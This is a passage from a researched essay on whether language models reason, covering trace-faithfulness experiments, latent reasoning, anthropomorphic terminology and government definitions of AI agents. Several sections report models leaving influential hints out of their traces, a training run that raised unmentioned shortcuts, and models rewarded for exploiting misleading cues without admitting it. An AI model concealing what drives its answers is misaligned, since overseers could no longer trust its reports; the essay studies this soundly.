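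Models that learned from correct traces sometimes reached a correct solution after an invalid trace. In mazes with corridors, 97.7 per cent of their correct solutions followed a valid trace. In a separate experiment, with searches longer than any in training, the share was as low as 51.8 per cent. Further training that rewarded only correct solutions could make invalid traces more common among correct solutions. For mazes with randomly placed walls, this training raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

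This is strong evidence that a model can benefit from writing a trace unrelated to its problem. It is weaker evidence about models whose traces are meaningful, because a model might use correct traces if it learned from them and find another method if it didn't. The experiment changed the traces in the training data, whereas the intervention test changes a step while the model is working. The standard of validity is also strict, because one illegal operation among thousands of tokens makes a whole trace invalid.

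Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment with models already trained on ordinary text. One question asked where else a man worked while employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966, and the correct answer was the History Museum of Armenia. A model trained on incorrect traces cited his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but still gave the correct answer.

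On questions like this, one small model scored 64 per cent after training on incorrect traces and 53 per cent after training on correct ones. But correct traces worked better on a second set of questions, by 26 to 20 per cent, and a larger model did slightly better with correct traces on the first set. All the models did better on the first set without any traces than with correct ones, so that set is a poor guide to problems that a model can solve only by writing down steps.

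Defenders of reasoning models doubt that such findings apply to the best systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that his company's model reasons "like a human would", and that anyone could look at the trace behind its solution to the unit distance problem in mathematics. But OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary of that trace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces, so outsiders can't check whether these traces are any more faithful than those of smaller models.

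### Hints that models use but don't mention

Nobody has an equivalent of the maze checker for ordinary questions, so researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They add a misleading hint to a question and look for cases in which it changes the model's answer. If the trace were a complete report of the model's reasoning, it would include the hint in those cases. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that reasoning models often left the hint out.

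*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4 per cent of these cases, only in its visible answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. In the remaining 32 per cent or so, it acknowledged the hint in both. In total, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace in about 88 per cent of cases and in its answer in about 33 per cent. By this measure, the traces were incomplete but far more informative than the answers.

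Training can make traces worse reports of a model's thinking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The card describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the content of the trace. During the run, the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

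### Why an unfaithful trace may still matter

A trace that leaves something out can still help cause the answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zaman and Srivastava, who object that many tests of faithfulness require a model to mention everything that influenced it. Suppose a hint in favour of option A leads a model to write a calculation that supports A, which then leads it to choose A. The model never mentions the hint, but the hint affects the answer through the trace, and changing the calculation would change the answer.

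Developers can also train models to report more of what influences their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues taught a model to acknowledge cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They then rewarded it for answers that matched misleading cues, which encouraged it to exploit them. The model admitted a cue's influence 8 per cent of the time before the first training, 42 per cent after it, and 94 per cent after the rewards. In the end, 6 per cent of its responses exploited a cue without admitting it, compared with 88 per cent for a model that had not been taught to acknowledge cues. A model could score well by claiming that every cue influenced it, so a full test should also check that it does not report an influence when there was none.

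People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable too. Someone who buys a brand because it is at eye level may sincerely say that they compared the quality. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, and note that people's explanations after the fact may reveal little about how they reached a conclusion. If thinking required an accurate report, people would often fail to think. This comparison shows that an unfaithful trace doesn't rule out thinking, but it gives no reason to believe that the trace itself is the thinking, just as a shopper's explanation is not what made them choose the brand.

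### Judging a solution by its answer

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* shows how a trace can leave out an important cause of a model's verdict. The researchers took correct solutions to maths problems and introduced flaws that left the final answer right, for example by deleting an essential step or making the argument circular. They then asked nine models to mark the solutions.

All nine models solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. But GPT-5 recognised only 51.6 per cent of the flawed solutions as flawed, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4 per cent. The gap was much smaller among 195 people who worked on an easier set. They solved 80.8 per cent of the problems and recognised 74.5 per cent of the flawed solutions.

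In one solution, the student claimed that Jeff must have 20 toy trucks because any other number would violate the "Law of Categorical Consistency". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks. According to a summary of its trace, the model set out to check the solution step by step, then credited the student with an equation the student had never written.

To see what such verdicts depended on, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted. They replaced the activations for the correct final answer with those for that answer plus one, and left the rest of the solution unchanged. This changed between 52 and 86 per cent of the verdicts.

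The changes in the traces are more revealing than the changed verdicts, since a wrong answer is a good reason to mark a solution down. When the answer was correct, the models overlooked the flaws in the reasoning or made excuses for them. After the swap, they were much more likely to identify those flaws, although the reasoning was the same. The original traces described the steps as sound but left out how much the correct answer had influenced that judgement. They were therefore poor reports of how the models reached the verdict, though they may still have helped cause it.

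### Reasoning without text

A model can also reason without writing anything. When Claude worked out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, the intermediate step, Texas, was in its activations, not in a written trace. Nwadike and colleagues make the same point about the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose reasoning became harder for others to observe after he lost his speech but was no less real.

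Some researchers have extended such hidden reasoning over many passes. An ordinary model must reduce the result of each pass to a single token before continuing. In 2024, Hao and colleagues trained a model to feed a vector from one pass directly into the next, so it could carry forward information that no single word expresses. Kambhampati and colleagues see some evidence that methods like this improve accuracy. They also think that requiring readable traces can reduce it. An early version of DeepSeek R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and its accuracy fell when its developers retrained it to write more readable ones.

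Nwadike and colleagues expect hidden reasoning to be limited in practice, because designs that repeat a computation internally usually need a fixed cap on the repetitions to run efficiently on modern hardware, while a written trace does not. Hidden steps are also harder for outsiders to check. This is a serious drawback for anyone evaluating a model, but the model can still meet the definition, which doesn't require representations to be readable.

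### Working memory, report, both or neither

Under this definition, the trace serves as working memory when the model uses what it has written as information about the problem. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then adds them to get 408. If changing the 68 to 78 makes the model answer 418, the written number represents the product of 17 and 4, and can misrepresent it. The text then carries representations, like the entries in the map robot's memory.

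The definition requires internal representations, and whether a trace is internal depends on what we count as the system. The model reads its own text back on every pass. If we count the network and its text as one system, the trace is internal to it, as a memory chip is to a robot. If we count only the network, the trace is external, more like a person's notes on paper, and the thinking happens as the network reads and adds to it.

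Reporting how the model reached its answer is a different role for a trace, and the usual training does little to promote it. If developers reward only correct answers, training preserves traces that help produce those answers, whether or not they inform a reader. Pavel Izmailov, who works on reasoning models at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this kind of training encourages faithful traces. A trace can still fill both roles, as the multiplication does if the model got 408 by adding the two products it wrote down.

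A string of dots fills neither role. It may let the network do more computation, but it represents nothing about the problem. The swapped maze traces probably fill neither role either, unless the models use them as a private code. They also pose a problem for *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), which argues that imitating people's step-by-step reasoning is itself a kind of reasoning because it can produce new information. A model that writes out a search of the wrong maze imitates the steps of a search, but it doesn't find its path through the right maze by following those steps. If it reasons about the right maze at all, it does so in its activations or while writing out the path.

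## Does the definition avoid anthropomorphism?

If researchers state the definition's conditions and test for them, they can apply it without projecting human traits onto machines. The definition still reflects a human viewpoint, because people chose the conditions and usually look for representations of things they already have concepts for.

A definition of thinking could be modelled on people without attributing anything human to the systems that meet it. The term "visible light" is similar. We call part of the spectrum visible because human eyes respond to it, and the boundaries would be different for bees, which see ultraviolet. But saying that a lamp gives off visible light attributes nothing human to the lamp, and an instrument can show whether the claim is right. The human viewpoint does harm only if someone concludes that a lamp with no visible light gives off nothing at all. In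 the same way, the definition could be accurate about the systems that meet it and still lead us to dismiss systems that do something just as sophisticated in another way.

### Would another word help?

People who read that a model "reasons" may imagine a person working through a problem, whatever definition they have been given. Grammar can have a similar effect. Freire and colleagues note that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb encourages readers to think of ChatGPT as an intentional speaker.

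*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* measured how common such phrasing is in computer science. It replaced words such as "system" or "model" with a gap and used a small language model to estimate which pronouns would fit. The score for a sentence is

*A* = log(*P*(he or she) / *P*(it))

and the sentence counts as anthropomorphic if *A* is above zero. In January 2023, 34 per cent of the abstracts it examined contained at least one such sentence, and by December 2024 the figure was 40 per cent. Among abstracts that mentioned large language models, it rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent. These figures show how researchers write, not how often they are wrong. A sentence about Othello-GPT keeping track of the board could score above zero and still be true.

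Højer proposes replacing "reasoning" with "inference", which he considers free of psychological connotations. In statistics, inference means generalising from a sample, and in machine learning it usually means prediction.

But "inference" has psychological connotations for philosophers. Boghossian uses it for something only a thinker can do, and denies that machines do it. Højer himself summarises common definitions of reasoning as thinking logically and systematically "to make an inference", so the two words are defined in terms of each other.

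The new word, "inference", also loses a distinction. If inference is just prediction, a network makes an inference whenever it produces an output, even if it only associates rain with wet streets. We would still want to know whether the model derived its conclusion from the premises. Højer has to add adjectives to ask this, writing of "logical and systematic inference". His two measures of how closely a model's outputs follow logic would give the same results whichever word he used.

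Some replacements correct a misleading word but often have associations of their own. Freire and colleagues list "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit" as proposed alternatives to "hallucination". "Mirage" correctly places the illusion in the user rather than the model, since a mirage deceives the person looking at it. But "confabulation" comes from the study of human memory, and "bullshit", meaning talk without concern for the truth, suggests a speaker capable of caring about it.

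Even a carefully qualified term may not settle a dispute. The cognitive scientists Yildirim and Paul credited language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning only statistical connections that allow useful predictions. Others replied that attributing even this much knowledge to the models was "misguided and downright dangerous".

### Looking for familiar concepts

Human concepts enter more directly when researchers decide what a system represents. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires a simple function from the world to the model. If nobody can describe the world mathematically, as with a reviewer's feelings, the function only has to be understandable to a person. Li and colleagues admit this class of functions is vague.

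A system with alien concepts could fail the test. Suppose a network sorts product reviews by a feature of their writers that nobody has a word for or can learn to recognise. The feature could be real, and the network could rely on it for its predictions just as another network relies on sentiment. But nobody could describe the function from the writers to the feature, so only the network that tracks sentiment would qualify.

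Machines seem to have some concepts that people lack, as *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game of its Go match against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that a general concept lay behind the move, but say nobody has yet understood that concept.

The chess program AlphaZero provides better evidence. Researchers had already found that the internal states of chess programs correlate with human concepts such as king safety. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that were new to people, then taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. Researchers looking only for familiar concepts would have missed these.

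The position on a chessboard is mathematically exact, so a concept without a name could still meet Li and colleagues' definition. The grandmasters' success also shows that people can learn concepts that were once alien to them. But people may not be able to learn every concept a machine might use.

Dropping the simplicity requirement would bring back the triviality problem, so it is more reasonable to keep the requirement and interpret failures cautiously. Passing the test is evidence that a network has a model, but failing it means only that researchers did not find one in the terms they tried.

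Familiar concepts can also mislead researchers when a test succeeds. Suppose a reviewer writes, "Wonderful, another charger that melts", and the sentiment neuron indicates a positive review. This is an error if the neuron represents the writer's sentiment, but not if it represents cheerful wording. The name "sentiment neuron" suggests the first interpretation before anyone has tested it. Labelling recordings "fly" or "no fly" had the same effect in the frog experiment.

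Hewitt and colleagues would call the machine's concept "sentiment*ₘ*", with the *m* standing for "machine". The label reminds researchers that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways they still have to discover. This is a good precaution, and it doesn't require giving up the claim that the neuron represents something.

### A template drawn from human deliberation

The general picture of thinking as an inner model plus reasoning also came from human examples. Craik began with someone designing a bridge, and Fodor with someone concluding that Moby Dick is a mammal. A system could fail to fit this picture because it lacks some feature of human deliberation that thinking doesn't require.

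One example would be a requirement that thoughts have the format of sentences. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn presented defenders of neural networks with a dilemma, which Millière and Buckner summarise. If networks cannot combine symbols, they cannot explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If they can explain it, they are just another way of building a traditional symbol-manipulating system. Someone who accepted this argument and defined thinking in terms of such symbols would have to say that a network can think only if it implements a system of that kind.

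In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni challenged the dilemma with a network trained on many small, randomly generated languages. Given a few examples from a new language, it could follow new combinations of instructions as accurately as people, and it made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations, such as instructions with more repetitions than its training examples had. Millière and Buckner explain that the disagreement depends on whether the standard is an ideal symbol system or human performance. People aren't perfectly systematic either, so it would be unfair to require machines to be.

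There is also evidence that language models combine information in a format unlike that of sentences. On some tasks, a model adds the same "binding" vector to the activations for a thing and for its attribute. After reading about a green cup and a red box, for example, it could add one vector to the activations for "green" and "cup" and another to those for "red" and "box". Philosophers disagree about whether such mechanisms amount to a language of thought. But the definition of thinking specifies no format, so we can apply it without settling that question.

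Millière and Rathkopf consider a broader objection that leaving the format open does not address. It may seem right to measure language models against people, because people are the only undisputed example of thinkers who use language and the models learn from what people have written. Millière and Rathkopf reply with Ali Boyle's idea of "investigative kinds", in which researchers start from human abilities but do not require a system to have them in the human form. Researchers can then revise their description of an ability based on what they find, which suggests further experiments. Eventually they might arrive at categories that fit machines better than people.

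This is a sensible way to do research, but it gives a definition only limited protection. Researchers can discover new formats for representations and new methods of reasoning, but if they decided that a thinker needed neither representations nor reasoning, they would be adopting a different definition. A system that coped with distant and future events without any internal state that stood for them would not be thinking by the present definition, however well it coped. Excluding such a system is harmless if the definition only picks out one way of being intelligent, but it would be anthropocentric to add that every other way must be inferior.

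### Assumptions in research

People can avoid describing AI in human terms and still make human-centred assumptions about it. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* identifies five such assumptions in work on language models. For each assumption, the table gives an example of how it has been useful and an alternative to it.

| Assumption | How it has helped | An alternative |
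|---|---|---|
| Human-like methods are the best way for models to do tasks | Writing out intermediate steps | Reasoning in activations, without words |
| Safe models must reason about human values | Training on people's preferences | Detailed rules for a particular role |
| Tests of models should resemble tests of people | Using existing exams | Tests based on problems specific to models |
| Human-like behaviour reflects human-like intentions | Describing problems such as flattery and deception | Treating the behaviour as role-play |
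| Using a model is like talking to a person | Chat interfaces that are easy to use | Structured forms for requests |

The paper recommends that researchers explore alternatives to the human-centred approaches more, without abandoning those approaches. The definition of thinking does not depend on any of the five assumptions. It allows reasoning without words, for instance, and does not require human-like intentions. But researchers still need tests to apply it, and they may borrow those tests from psychology.

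Millière and Rathkopf warn that such tests can underestimate models. One mistake, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen included a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

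The form of the question also affects how competent a model appears. Hu and Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The models often looked more competent in the comparison, because it did not require them to answer questions about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a similar result for false-belief tests, which examine whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model that has not learned to answer in the required format may still give the correct continuation a higher probability.

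A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal computation as many times as its users allow. It had to complete a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". With few repetitions it chose "jars", but with more it chose "glow sticks", the correct answer. Someone who tested it only with few repetitions might have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

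These cases don't mean that we can explain away every failure. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or outperformed the average person on a range of analogy puzzles like "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the order of the alphabet was changed, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

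Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting letters, which models did badly without tools. This explanation is plausible, but someone could equally say that keeping track of the letters' order is part of seeing the analogy. A claim that something other than poor reasoning caused a model's failure needs evidence, just as a claim that the model can reason does. A fair test here would be to give the model each letter's position and see whether its answers improve.

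### What governments say about AI agents

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) reviews eleven definitions and frameworks for AI agents, mostly from governments and international bodies. These agents are systems that use tools such as web search or databases to carry out tasks in several steps. Osmond and Jego say the most common error is "definitional anthropomorphism", which means defining these systems by human mental abilities. For example, a European Commission report refers to agents' ability to "make judgment calls and weigh tradeoffs", and the government of New South Wales describes agents that can "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". Osmond and Jego object even to a statement by Britain's data protection regulator that agents mimic some types of reasoning.

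Osmond and Jego's main objection is that a language model predicts tokens rather than deliberating. As an argument that agents don't reason, this repeats the redescription fallacy. The map robot works out a detour just by changing bits in its memory. To show that an agent doesn't reason, Osmond and Jego would need evidence that its states represent nothing, or that what they represent doesn't affect how one state leads to the next.

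They also find such words hard to avoid. Their proposed definition of an agentic system includes "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", and elsewhere they write of a "perception-reasoning-action loop".

Their criticism is more convincing when the official texts leave the mental terms undefined. The phrase "judgment calls" may suggest that an agent can be responsible for its decisions, but this does not follow from its having representations and reasoning over them. The claim that agents learn continuously can also mislead, because most agents run on models whose weights no longer change. Such an agent may store notes and retrieve them for later tasks. The notes could serve as memory if they guide what it does next, but the network has not learned anything.

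Osmond and Jego worry mostly about what undefined terms lead regulators to inspect. If an agent reads personal data it doesn't need, they would examine the access its developers gave it rather than its supposed judgement. This is good advice whether or not the agent reasons. But they also criticise the European Union's AI Act for relying on foreseeable uses, because agents find new routes to their goals that developers can't foresee. An agent's ability to find these routes depends partly on how well it can combine what it represents into new plans, so regulators have some reason to care about reasoning as well as permissions.

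### Keeping, replacing or inventing terms

We could respond to these problems by keeping "representation" and "reasoning" with explicit conditions, replacing them with plainer terms, or inventing new concepts.

The first approach, which Freire and colleagues accept, lets researchers use existing work on people and animals, including tests that can show that a claim is false. But readers may forget the conditions, and writers may rely on the everyday associations when it suits them.

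Plainer terms are safer when we know little about how a model works. Melanie Mitchell recommends saying that a system's output contains an answer rather than that the system knows it. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer "intermediate computations" to "reasoning" for the text a model writes before answering. These phrases are accurate, but they leave out differences that researchers may have evidence for. Block's lookup machine also produces outputs that contain answers. A string of dots and a multiplication that the model uses to find its answer could both be called intermediate computations. If we used only the plainer terms, we could not report that one system reasons and another doesn't, even after experiments had shown it.

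Conceptual engineering is philosophers' term for designing concepts to serve a purpose. Chalmers did something like this when he proposed "generalized propositional attitudes", which play roles like those of beliefs and desires without requiring a mind. Hewitt and colleagues went further and added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only a vector for each word, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Using one of these words in a prompt made the model follow limits on the length of its answers, and using another made its answers more varied. They also created a word for the model's own standard of a good answer, so that they could ask for answers that met this standard and examine them.

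Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough, because a longer description can always explain a new concept. They reply that describing a house every time we wanted to mention one would be impractical, and that the word also lets us form others, such as "houseboat". But they acknowledge that naming a concept isn't the same as understanding it. A label such as "sentiment*ₘ*" can prevent a false assumption, but researchers still have to find out what the neuron represents.

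New labels are therefore most useful for the contents of a model's states, where familiar names lead researchers to assume too much. There is less reason to replace "representation" and "reasoning", since researchers can say what role each word refers to and test for it. In law, however, a rule about which databases an agent may change can name the permissions directly, so an inspector can check them without deciding whether the agent reasons.
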